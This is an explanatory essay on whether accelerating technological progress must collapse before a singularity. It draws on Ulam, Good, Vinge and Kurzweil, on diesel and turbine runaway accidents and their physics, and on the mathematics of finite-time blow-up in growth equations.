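# Must accelerating technology break down? The runaway engine and the singularity

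## The suspicion that accelerating systems fall apart

The technological singularity is a supposed transition, usually driven by machine intelligence, beyond which past experience no longer guides forecasts. People who expect it generally start from the observation that technology helps to produce more technology, so progress accelerates. But many people suspect that systems that keep speeding up eventually fall apart, like a runaway engine that keeps gaining speed after the driver can no longer slow it, and then wrecks itself. If technology is like that, it will fail before it reaches any singularity.

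The suspicion also takes more everyday forms. The economics columnist Martin Wolf, writing about government borrowing in *The tree of debt must stop growing* (2024), cites a German adage that trees don't grow to the sky, and adds that at some point the tree's own weight becomes too much for it. Wolf's addition introduces the idea of collapse. The adage itself means only that trees stop growing, and a tree that has stopped growing can stand for centuries.

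Wolf pairs the adage with a remark by Herbert Stein, who chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers under President Nixon: "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." Barry Popik's page on Stein's law, which collects early uses of the saying, lists it in the record of a congressional hearing and in the *Boston Globe*, both from January 1986. Stein meant something closer to reassurance, though people often quote the remark as a warning. He made it in a discussion of the balance-of-payments deficit, and Stein (1997) explained it as a reply to people who think that a trend that cannot last requires action to stop it, even immediately. The law gives no date for the stop, and Wolf observed in 2024 that the American deficits Stein had in mind had still not stopped. It also leaves open how the trend will end, and how badly, as the Cato Institute's *How Debt Crisis Will Stop* points out.

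### Four accounts of accelerating progress

The claim that this suspicion opposes has four well-known versions, which differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. The earliest is a single sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date, and since Ulam was reporting a conversation, it is hard to tell how much of the wording was von Neumann's. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry about progress ending, namely that present curiosities in science might cease.

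The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would need to make no further inventions, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) had already used the word "explosion" and left open both utopia and human extermination as outcomes. Good (1962) expected an "explosive development in science" once people could teach a machine how it was built and ask it for a better design. His argument does not establish how fast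 the explosion would run or where it would stop. The 1966 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good did not regard the machine chiefly as a hazard.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its current name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap with humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and he defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas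 he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He credited Good with recognizing the runaway but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would not be anyone's tool.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from a historical trend. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up. As a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and this second feedback loop raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil treated technology as the continuation of biological evolution. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. When one technical method is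 exhausted, he expected another to take over, an argument discussed below with S-curves. He called the singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history" but added that mathematically there is no rupture and growth rates "remain finite", however large. Unlike Vinge, he thought people could already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

Ulam reported an impression, Good reasoned from a definition, Vinge predicted the loss of foresight and control, and Kurzweil extended a curve, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. If computing power stopped improving tomorrow, Kurzweil's law would be in serious doubt, but Good's reasoning about what an ultraintelligent machine could do, if anyone ever built one, would be unaffected. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term in the literature, from accelerating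 change to the emergence of superintelligence. One of them is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, though he notes that few people, if any, consider this plausible.

### The suspicion as an argument

Set out in steps, the suspicion looks like this:

1. Technological progress is speeding up through its own feedback.
2. No such process can continue forever in a finite world.
3. Such processes end in breakdown.
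4. The breakdown comes before anything that deserves the name singularity.

Feedback means that the result of a process acts back on the process. In positive feedback, which is not necessarily good, an increase causes further increase. In an epidemic, for example, each infected person infects others, who infect others again. Negative feedback opposes a change. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room cools and off when the room is warm again. The strength of a feedback loop can vary widely. *Places to Intervene in a System*, an essay by the systems analyst Donella Meadows in Nonprofit Quarterly, gives interest rates and birth rates as examples of numbers that determine the strength of a positive loop.

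Most real processes contain both positive and negative feedback loops. As an epidemic grows, fewer people are left to infect, and this slows its growth. Positive feedback in technology can therefore explain why progress might accelerate for a time, but how long the acceleration lasts depends on how soon the negative feedback becomes strong.

The opening step has some evidence behind it. Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The shrinking doubling time means that the growth rate itself was rising. But these figures cover only computers, and "technological progress" is much broader. The novelist Bruce Sterling (2004), in *The Singularity*, remarked that computer networks had accelerated wildly and water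 networks had not. He also complained that people who leave "intelligence" undefined find it very easy "to divide by zero" and arrive at infinite speed. His complaint also applies to the suspicion, because it is hard to say that a process must break down without first specifying the process.

The claim that growth cannot go on forever is stronger, at least for anything that consumes matter and energy. Sandberg makes the most generous assumption, that a civilisation spreads through space at the speed of light. The volume it can reach still grows only as the cube of the elapsed time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube, so its use of resources cannot keep growing exponentially. The case is less clear for knowledge, culture and other forms of value. Physical law limits how much information a region of space can hold, but those limits are very wide, and a shortage of raw materials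 need not limit ideas as it limits steel production. We can grant for present purposes that growth must end, but there is a problem with the next step in the argument.

### Three senses of "break down"

In ordinary speech, a process breaks down when its growth slows to a stop, when the system is destroyed, or when the model that described it no longer applies. The suspicion that accelerating systems fall apart is compelling because it suggests destruction, but much of the evidence for it comes from cases where growth slowed.

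A technology can stop accelerating and still work. Vinge himself described such a case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he imagined that engineers might prove unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing new hardware. Performance would then level off, leaving people with some very powerful machines but no way to push them further, and no machine would ever "wake up". Vinge thought such a time would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

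The runaway engine is an example of destruction, in which damage leaves the system unable to go on working. Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, applied the idea to a whole society, which "could be dismembered" as some people kept up with each new technology and others fell behind, still feeling its pull but no longer understanding it. Brand based this on the metaphor of a traveller stretched like taffy by a black hole, and he didn't measure how much acceleration a society can bear. Destruction and acceleration also occur together in a version of the singularity that Sandberg classifies as a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection brings bigger benefits and more instability until a crisis, after which the system has to behave differently.

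A model can stop applying while the thing it describes carries on. Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking on the singularity at the centre of a black hole, where "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". The physicist's ability to calculate fails there. Vinge's fictional characters, whom Brand also quotes, mean the same kind of breakdown when they call the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down". Brand's short essay discusses the breakdown of prediction and the dismemberment of a society only a few paragraphs apart, so a reader can easily take one as support for the other.

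The name "singularity" adds to the confusion. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), in a passage on Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the term to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it heads toward infinity, and identifies the function with the rate of progress. Kurzweil noted that his own growth rates stay finite. Vinge, in the slides of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a singularity as "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Sandberg regrets that the word has led people to assume that some quantity must become infinite and to dismiss the subject as unphysical. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard such infinities as idealisations that do not occur in reality but foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. The new regime might be a plateau, a collapse or something nobody has described. An infinite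 answer shows that the equation no longer applies, and more evidence is needed to determine which of these follows.

Vinge defines a singularity as a point where our models must be discarded. If "breakdown" means that the model fails, a person who predicts a breakdown agrees with him.

### From stopping to falling apart

The suspicion is that accelerating systems destroy themselves, which does not follow from the fact that growth must end. *Leverage Points*, a summary of Meadows's ideas, says the epidemic will end either because a balancing loop catches up with it or because it destroys itself. Both endings satisfy Stein's law. In an example from public finance, the Cato Institute piece quotes Willie Brown, a former speaker of the California Assembly, on whether lavish public pensions would bankrupt the state. Brown thought they would not. He guessed that California would simply stop paying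 them, which would hurt the pensioners but leave the state in existence.

A defender of the suspicion needs a further argument to show that an accelerating system will be destroyed rather than just stop. The argument could be that the opposing forces arrive too late or are too weak, or that speed itself does the damage, as it does in an engine whose parts tear loose. Either might be true of technology, but neither follows from the fact that the world is finite.

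In his later talks, Vinge took the alternatives to his own prediction seriously. His 2005 slides include the possibility that "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law", where Murphy's law is the joke that whatever can go wrong will, and Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He proposed that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system might rise only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Suppose a thousandfold gain in hardware raises the ceiling on software by three units. The next thousandfold gain would raise it by three more, so exponential growth in hardware would raise the ceiling only linearly. The symptoms Vinge listed were failures of large software projects, hardware demand that lags behind Moore's law, and software too poor to support radical hardware research. In his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), given earlier that year, this kind of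 levelling off ends in an equilibrium, and some programmers, perhaps naively, are relieved that they will finally have time to do things right.

The same slides present catastrophe as a separate possibility, with humans as their own worst enemies, "all trapped in one very small place". Vinge concluded that the singularity was not at all a sure thing, but was "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon". He was ranking it only against other futures without a catastrophe, and he added that the singularity could itself be catastrophic.

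Vinge went further in 2007, in a talk about futures in which no singularity comes. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, he called their common condition "The Age of Failed Dreams", in which software keeps failing. In the hopeful case, described in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge's own text for the talk, population declines peacefully and living standards become high everywhere. The scenario he thought most probable was "The Wheel of Time", which the Long Now Foundation (2007) summarised as a series of catastrophes and recoveries of various sizes, with archaeologists among the heroes because they can recover lost tools. This is the closest Vinge came to the suspicion that accelerating systems fall apart, but these civilisations rebuild themselves, which a wrecked engine cannot do. Acceleration also need not cause the catastrophes,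 since a war or a natural disaster could strike a world whose technology had not changed for a century.

The last step of the argument is that breakdown comes before the singularity, and this needs its own evidence. A singularity of Vinge's kind does not require endless growth. In the USENIX talk he asked only that exponential growth in hardware continue "at least long enough to create our post-human successors", so growth could stop the day after and the singularity would still have happened. Popik records, beside Stein's law, a 1986 line in which Stein made the general point that people who never do anything that they cannot go on doing forever "will never do very much". Stein's law gives neither the level at which acceleration starts to do serious damage nor the level at which the transition begins. To show that breakdown comes first, one would have to estimate both levels and show that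 the first is lower.

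## How an engine runs away, and when it breaks

For an engine, mechanics can supply both the speed at which it breaks and the speed at which it would otherwise level off.

An engine's speed depends on a balance of torques, a torque being the turning effect of a force. Burning fuel drives the shaft round, while friction and the load, such as a generator or the wheels of a truck, resist it. Newton's second law, applied to rotation, gives:

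moment of inertia × rate of change of speed = driving torque − load torque − friction torque

The moment of inertia measures how strongly a body resists a change in its rotation, and heavy parts far from the axis add the most to it. When the torques on the engine cancel, its speed stays constant, however high it is.

Suppose an engine and its flywheel have a moment of inertia of 2 kg m². The fuel supplies 260 newton-metres of torque, of which the load takes 200 and friction takes 60, and the engine turns steadily at 200 radians per second, or about 1,900 revolutions per minute (rpm). If the load suddenly disconnects and the fuel supply doesn't change, there is a surplus of 200 newton-metres. If friction also stays the same, the engine gains 100 radians per second every second and doubles its speed in two seconds.

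Whether the speed settles again depends on how the torques change as the engine turns faster. A fan's air resistance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a motor driving a fan soon meets enough resistance to hold it steady. A diesel engine given a fixed dose of fuel per stroke produces roughly the same torque over a wide range of speeds. With the load gone, it may meet little resistance until it is turning dangerously fast. *Diesel Engine Fundamentals*, a US Department of Energy handbook, describes the diesel as "not self-speed-limiting" and therefore in need of a governor, a device that senses the speed and adjusts the fuel.

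### How a diesel engine runs away

A petrol engine uses a throttle to restrict the air and spark plugs to light the mixture. A diesel engine has no spark plugs and normally controls its torque without a throttle. Each cylinder fills with air, the piston compresses the air until it is hot enough to ignite fuel, and an injector sprays the fuel in. The driver or the governor controls the torque by changing the amount of fuel injected. At idle that amount is small and leaves most of the oxygen unused, so any other fuel that gets into the cylinder can burn too.

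Runaway begins when fuel enters the engine without passing through the injector. The engine may draw in flammable vapour with the air, or it may burn its own lubricating oil, which can leak past the seals of a turbocharger, the exhaust-driven compressor that forces air into many diesels. The heat of compression ignites this stray fuel. The driving torque now exceeds the load and friction, so the engine speeds up and the governor reduces the injected fuel, which may be enough for a while. But if the stray fuel alone supplies more torque than the load and friction absorb, the engine will keep gaining speed even after the governor cuts off the injected fuel completely.

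The driver can't stop the engine by the usual methods either. Switching off the ignition stops a petrol engine because it stops the sparks, but OSHA's *Internal Combustion Engines as Ignition Sources*, a 2012 fact sheet from the US workplace-safety agency, warns that this does not work on a diesel. Stopping the normal fuel supply also fails, because the fuel is already in the intake air. The Government of Ontario's *Alert* (2025) lists disengaging the load as another usual method that fails. In the torque balance, this removes one of the two torques that hold the engine back. For an engine running on vapour, OSHA recommends cutting off the air, preferably with an automatic valve.

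The large diesel generators on Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that burned in 2010 after its crew lost control of a well, illustrate the difference between cutting an engine's fuel and cutting its air. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), each engine had three overspeed devices that would shut off its fuel, but none that directly closed its air intake. A computer was supposed to cut both if an engine ran 13% above its rated speed, and the crew could also close the intakes by hand. Some survivors testified that the generators sped up in the seconds before the explosions. No independent data confirm or refute the order of events, and investigators never determined what ignited the gas, so the case is better evidence about how the safeguards were designed than about what the engines did.

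### Surplus torque and feedback

In a cloud of fuel vapour, an engine that turns faster draws in more air and fuel each second. This apparent positive feedback raises the engine's power, but torque depends on how much fuel burns per revolution. In a uniform cloud, an engine without a turbocharger takes in about the same amount of vapour per revolution at any speed. Its torque therefore stays roughly constant, and its speed rises at a roughly constant rate until friction grows or the cylinders fill less completely.

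Speed feeds back on torque only if running faster brings more fuel into each stroke. A turbocharger can do this, because as the engine speeds up, its exhaust drives the compressor harder, which packs more air and vapour into every cylinder. A leaking seal can have a similar effect if faster running and hotter, thinner oil increase the leak. The law firm Arnold & Itkin, citing guidance for owners of Ram diesel trucks, describes an engine that consumes its lubricating oil and runs faster and faster until it fails or seizes. That fits a feedback loop, although a constant surplus of torque would also make the engine speed up. Even with feedback, the torque is limited because a cylinder can burn only as much fuel as its oxygen allows.

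A machine can wreck itself without this kind of feedback. On 9 November 1991, operators at the Salem Unit 2 nuclear power plant were testing the devices that protect its steam turbine from overspeed, or spinning faster than its design allows. Ornstein reconstructed what happened in *Operating Experience Feedback Report*, a 1995 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A drop in oil pressure lasting a second and a half shut down the reactor. The steam valves began to close, then started to reopen when the pressure recovered. Thirty seconds after the shutdown signal, the generator disconnected from the grid, as designed, and the turbine lost its load while steam was still flowing.

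Three electrically operated valves should have protected the turbine, but all three had stuck. An operator was also holding a test lever that disabled the mechanical overspeed trip. The turbine, designed to run at 1,800 rpm, reached an estimated 2,900. Blades tore through a steel casing an inch and a quarter thick, and some fragments landed more than 100 yards away. The vibration broke seals and an oil line, and escaping hydrogen exploded and set the oil on fire. The only person hurt was a security officer, who inhaled smoke, but the plant stood idle for six months, and Ornstein gives cost estimates from $100 million to $600 million.

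The turbine ran away because it had steam and no load. Its speed did not have to increase its steam supply. That kind of feedback can make a runaway faster, but the rotor responds to the speed it has reached, whatever the cause. Two of the stuck valves had failed a test three weeks earlier, but staff had allowed the turbine to start because they thought a double failure was not credible and suspected the test procedure was at fault.

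### How a runaway ends

Some runaways end without destroying the engine. A vapour cloud may disperse, or someone may close the air intake in time. The speed may also level off by itself, because as the engine speeds up, friction rises and the cylinders fill less completely, having less time to fill on each intake stroke. If the weakening drive and the growing resistance balance at a speed the parts can bear, the engine will keep running at that speed until something else changes.

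Loss of lubrication can destroy an engine well before it spins fast enough to burst. Moving metal parts normally slide on a film of oil, and if the film fails they rub, heat up and may seize. Running out of fuel would save an engine that is running on a vapour cloud, but an engine burning its own oil loses its lubricant as it uses up its fuel. The speed itself may also break a part. OSHA warns that continued overspeed can cause an engine to "blow apart" and ignite flammable material around it.

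The Government of Ontario describes an accident of this kind. Workers were using a vacuum truck to suck up a dry chemical when its tank already held flammable liquid. The vacuum drew vapour out of the tank and blew it towards another diesel truck idling nearby. That truck's engine oversped and failed, igniting the vapour between the two trucks and burning three workers.

At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an engine may have done far greater harm before it broke. *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's official account, traces the disaster to a 170-foot tower that operators overfilled while restarting a unit. Their gauge showed the level falling while the liquid climbed to 158 feet. Liquid hydrocarbons spilled into the pipework, forced open the relief valves and flooded a disposal drum, then shot out of its stack in a geyser about 20 feet high. About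 7,600 gallons came out in 107 seconds, breaking into droplets that evaporated and fed a spreading cloud.

A diesel pickup truck was idling about 25 feet from the drum. Several witnesses saw or heard its engine over-revving when the cloud reached it. Two saw the truck catch fire shortly before the explosion, and one saw sparks leave it after a backfire and ignite the cloud. This is consistent with OSHA's account of backfires, in which too rich a mixture sends unburnt fuel into the hot exhaust, where it can ignite and throw out flame. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in or near trailers and injured 180 people.

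CSB called the truck the most likely ignition point but did not rule out that other sources also ignited the cloud. BP's investigators, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, concluded more cautiously that the source was "probably a running vehicle engine". Neither group said the engine caused the release of the hydrocarbons that fuelled the blast. With that much vapour present, another spark might also have ignited it. The truck shows that a runaway engine can be disastrous for its surroundings even if it never reaches the speed at which its parts would burst.

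### The stress in a spinning rim

We can find that speed from the simplest part that can burst, a thin rim spinning about its centre. Every piece of the rim moves in a circle, so something must keep pulling it inward. In a rim without spokes, only the neighbouring pieces can provide that pull.

Let the rim have radius r, cross-sectional area A and density ρ, and let it move at speed v. A short piece spanning a small angle θ, measured in radians, has length rθ and mass ρArθ. Motion in a circle requires an inward force equal to mass times v²/r, which for this piece is ρAv²θ. The tension F in the rim pulls the piece at both ends. Because the rim curves, the two pulls point in slightly different directions, and together they give an inward force of Fθ. Setting the two forces equal gives F = ρAv², and dividing by the area gives the stress, or force per unit area:

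stress = density × (rim speed)²

Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the stress. The area cancels out, so a thicker rim is no safer. It has more metal to carry the tension, but also proportionally more metal to hold in. A stronger material helps, but at the same density, a rim needs four times the strength to survive twice the speed.

Take, as an illustration, a cast-iron flywheel of 2 m radius. Grey cast iron has a density of about 7,200 kg per cubic metre, and its tensile strength, the pull at which it breaks, varies a good deal by grade. With a mid-range value of 200 megapascals (MPa), the formula gives these figures:

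| Rotation (rpm) | Rim speed (m/s) | Stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 30 | 6.5 |
| 286 | 60 | 26 |
| 573 | 120 | 104 |
| 796 | 167 | 200 (breaks) |

At 143 rpm the rim carries about 3% of the stress that would break it. Because stress grows with the square of speed, the rim would break at about five and a half times that speed. At 573 rpm it carries only about half its breaking stress, but a further 39% rise in speed destroys it.

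A real flywheel would probably burst at a lower speed. Spokes hold back the rim at some points and let it bend between them, bolted joints are weaker than solid metal, and castings contain flaws. If a flaw halved the strength to 100 MPa, the calculated bursting speed would fall to about 563 rpm. Solid discs and turbine rotors are stressed in more complicated ways, but the stress from rotation still rises with the square of the speed. At 2,900 rpm, the Salem turbine's rotating parts bore about 2.6 times the rotational stress they bore at 1,800 rpm.

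### Which limit comes first

An illustrative model puts the feedback, the drag and the bursting speed together. Let w be an engine's speed in radians per second, and suppose that its speed changes each second by:

0.5w − 0.001w²

The term 0.5w represents a driving torque that grows with speed, which is positive feedback, and 0.001w² represents drag, which grows faster than the drive. At 100 radians per second, about 955 rpm, the drive adds 50 and the drag takes away 10, so the engine gains 40 radians per second every second. At 500, both terms equal 250 and the speed stops rising. An engine that starts below 500 speeds up more and more slowly as it nears 500 and never passes it.

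A rotor that bursts at 400 fails before the engine can level off at 500. Solving the equation gives the time from 100 to 400 as 2 × ln 16, or about 5.5 seconds, where ln is the natural logarithm. A rotor that bursts at 600 survives in the same engine with the same feedback. By the square law, it carries about 69% of its breaking stress when the engine settles at 500.

The rotor that bursts at 400 does so after the engine's acceleration has started to fall. Acceleration peaks at a speed of 250, about 2.8 seconds after the engine passes 100. The growth rate, which is the acceleration divided by the current speed, falls throughout, from 40% per second at 100 to 10% per second at 400. Someone watching only the acceleration would think the danger was passing, but the stress depends on speed and keeps rising until the rotor breaks.

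Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the outcome. With 50% more drag, the engine levels off at about 333 and the weaker rotor survives. It also survives if someone cuts off the air four seconds after the engine passes 100, because the speed has reached only about 324 by then. Without drag, the speed would grow exponentially, passing 400 after 2.8 seconds and 600 after 3.6. If the fuel and lubrication lasted, any rotor would eventually burst, but still at a finite speed.

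We therefore cannot tell from the feedback alone whether the engine will break. We also need to know how strong the drag is, how long it will be until the fuel runs out or someone cuts off the air, how well the engine is lubricated, and at what speed its parts burst. Whether it breaks depends on which of these limits it reaches first.

Real turbines vary as widely as the imagined rotors in how much overspeed they can withstand. Ornstein lists a turbine at the San Onofre nuclear plant that reached 133% of its normal speed in 1972 without throwing fragments through its casing. In 1970, a Mitsubishi rotor burst at 117% during a factory test and threw an eight-ton piece eight-tenths of a mile. At the British power station Uskmouth in 1956, sludge jammed both the control valves and the emergency valves, and the turbine reached 170% before its low-pressure rotor burst.

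Some rotors broke without running away. Ornstein summarises a 1973 survey by S. Bush of 21 turbine failures between 1950 and 1972. In 14 of them, fragments pierced the casing. Five of those 14 turbines oversped after valves stuck. The other nine failed at or near normal running speed because their rotating parts had manufacturing or design defects.

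## What it means for growth to accelerate

When people say that technological progress is accelerating, they may mean that technology improves by a larger amount each year or by a larger percentage each year. The first can happen without the second, which is why people often confuse "exponential" with "accelerating".

Suppose something starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year. It gains 3 in the first year. After a century it stands at about 1,920 and gains 58 in the following year. The yearly gain is now nineteen times as large, but the growth rate is still 3% and the doubling time is still about 23 years, so growth has not sped up in proportional terms. On a graph covering five centuries, this growth looks flat for most of that time and then shoots upwards. But if we end the graph a century earlier and rescale the vertical axis, the same bend appears a century earlier.

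Economic growth rates have stayed roughly constant for long stretches of history. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, making it about twenty times as high. The growth rate did not rise during that period, even though it included electrification and the computer.

A growth rate can also rise once and stay at its new level. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* distinguishes this permanent increase from continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising without bound. Its example of a permanent increase is the Industrial Revolution, which raised the world's growth rate from near zero to over 2% a year. Growth accelerated during the change, then became roughly exponential again at a higher rate.

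In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide continuous acceleration into two types. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They think Kurzweil expected the first and Vinge predicted the second in his 1993 essay, although Vinge wrote in later slides that nothing need become infinite.

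### The power-law growth equation

A single equation can describe growth that slows, growth at a constant rate and growth that runs to infinity:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of whatever is growing, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time at a given moment. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the present level affects the gain. Economists often use equations of this form. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what such equations imply for AI systems that help build better AI systems.

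Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1). When r is 1, the growth rate stays at k, and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and at r = 0.8 each doubling of A lowers it by 13%. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and at r = 1.2 each doubling raises it by 15%. Whether r is above or below 1 for technology depends on whether discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder, a question discussed below with self-improving technology.

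Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so that the growth rate starts at 50% a year with continuous compounding. For any r other than 1, the solution is A^(1−r) = 1 + (1−r)kt, where t is time in years. When r = 0.8, A = (1 + 0.1t)⁵, and when r = 1.2, A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)⁵. When r = 1, A = e^(0.5t).

| Year | A when r = 0.8 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
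| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 8 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 9.9 | 31.2 | 141 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r at 0.8, A gains 0.5 a year at the start and 8 a year by year ten, but its growth rate halves, from 50% to 25%. Growth is therefore accelerating only if it is measured by the yearly gain. With r at 1.2, the growth rate reaches 100% at year five and 500% at year nine. This is hyperbolic growth. As year ten approaches, 1 − 0.1t shrinks towards zero, and A passes every finite number.

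In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce an infinity, and then found that any exponent above 1 would do. Moving the exponent closer to 1 delays the infinity but does not remove it. In our illustration, the infinity comes at year 200 when r is 1.01 and at year 2,000 when r is 1.001.

Over a short period it would be hard to tell such cases apart. After ten years, A is about 132 for r = 0.99, 148 for r = 1 and 169 for r = 1.01. Yet for r = 0.99 the growth rate will keep falling forever, while for r = 1.01 A will become infinite in year 200. Ord warns that measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy, so if the true value is near the border, it will be extremely hard to tell which side it is on.

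### When a rising growth rate leads to infinity

In the power-law equation, a growth rate that rises without bound always takes A to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that other kinds of growth need not do this. Suppose a capability grows by 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and so on. He calculates that it would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After one year it would be about 1,300 times its starting level, and after two years about three trillion times, but it would still be finite at every date.

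To see when an infinity does occur, we can add up the time each doubling takes. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, imagine a population of two that initially grows at 2% a year, which doubles it in 34.65 years. The growth rate doubles each time the population does, so the second doubling takes half as long as the first and the third takes a quarter as long. After almost 61 years there are only 16 individuals. But because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, all the doublings together take only twice 34.65 years, or 69.3 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the next nine years, and the population becomes infinite.

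Ord states the general rule. Let dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed at which A grows when it has reached a given level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the driver's speed. The time A needs to climb from its starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges, meaning it adds up to a finite number, A becomes infinite at time t*. If it diverges, A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay positive, since A would otherwise stop growing at a finite value.

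For r = 1.2 in our illustration, the first doubling takes 1.29 years and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take ten years in total. For r = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years, so the total time grows without limit.

Ord's counterexample to the idea that super-exponential growth must reach infinity is:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which has no upper limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises slowly, by the same amount with each doubling of A. After n doublings the growth rate is roughly proportional to n, so the next doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the terms from 1/5 to 1/8, and there are endlessly many such groups. The integral therefore diverges.

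The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which is doubly exponential growth. A squares at regular intervals, whereas under exponential growth it would double. If A starts at 2 and t is in years, A reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at intervals of a little over eight months. After ten years A has more than 6,600 digits, but it remains finite at every date.

Slightly stronger feedback makes growth reach infinity in a finite time again. If we square the logarithm, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1/n², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 2. Moravec found this threshold by trying out equations. He used 1 + log x instead of log x so that growth could start from 1, and got a double exponential. When he squared that factor, he wrote, "the singularity is back".

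### Why Kurzweil preferred the logarithm

Equations such as A log A describe growth in the narrow band between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil thought that technology fell into this band. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, he said he found it hard to justify making knowledge grow in proportion to its size raised to a power greater than 1. It seemed easier to justify multiplying one factor proportional to size by another proportional to its logarithm.

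Kurzweil's example was the internet. He supposed that the network's value to each user rises only as the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord had reasoned the same way about AI researchers before he came across Kurzweil's argument. Each researcher might contribute a little more when there are more colleagues to learn from, and if that benefit grows as a logarithm, the result is again A log A.

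Kurzweil thought doubly exponential growth was already visible in historical data. He doubted there would be a mathematical singularity, because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But a finite world cannot sustain doubly exponential growth for long either. Estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80 digits, and the A log A example passed 6,600 digits in ten years. Both kinds of equation must eventually fail, so we can't use the finiteness of the world to decide which is more accurate before then.

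Sandberg questions the model Kurzweil published in 2001, which produces doubly exponential growth by assuming that the resources devoted to computing rise exponentially, independently of knowledge. It is not clear why growing knowledge should not also increase those resources, since it makes an economy richer. With that feedback, Sandberg argues, the model would have a finite-time singularity. The feedback would have to be strong enough, though, because logarithmic feedback would leave growth doubly exponential.

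Whether growth will explode would be hard to settle by measurement, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) for values of A up to infinity. Two processes could follow the same equation until A reaches a million and different equations after that, so that only one heads for an infinity. Ord accepts that growth measured over a limited range is some evidence of what will happen later, but it can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. The calculation also assumes that every gain feeds back at once. If each round of improvement takes time, an infinity is much harder to reach, as discussed below for self-improving technology.

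### How the answer depends on the measure

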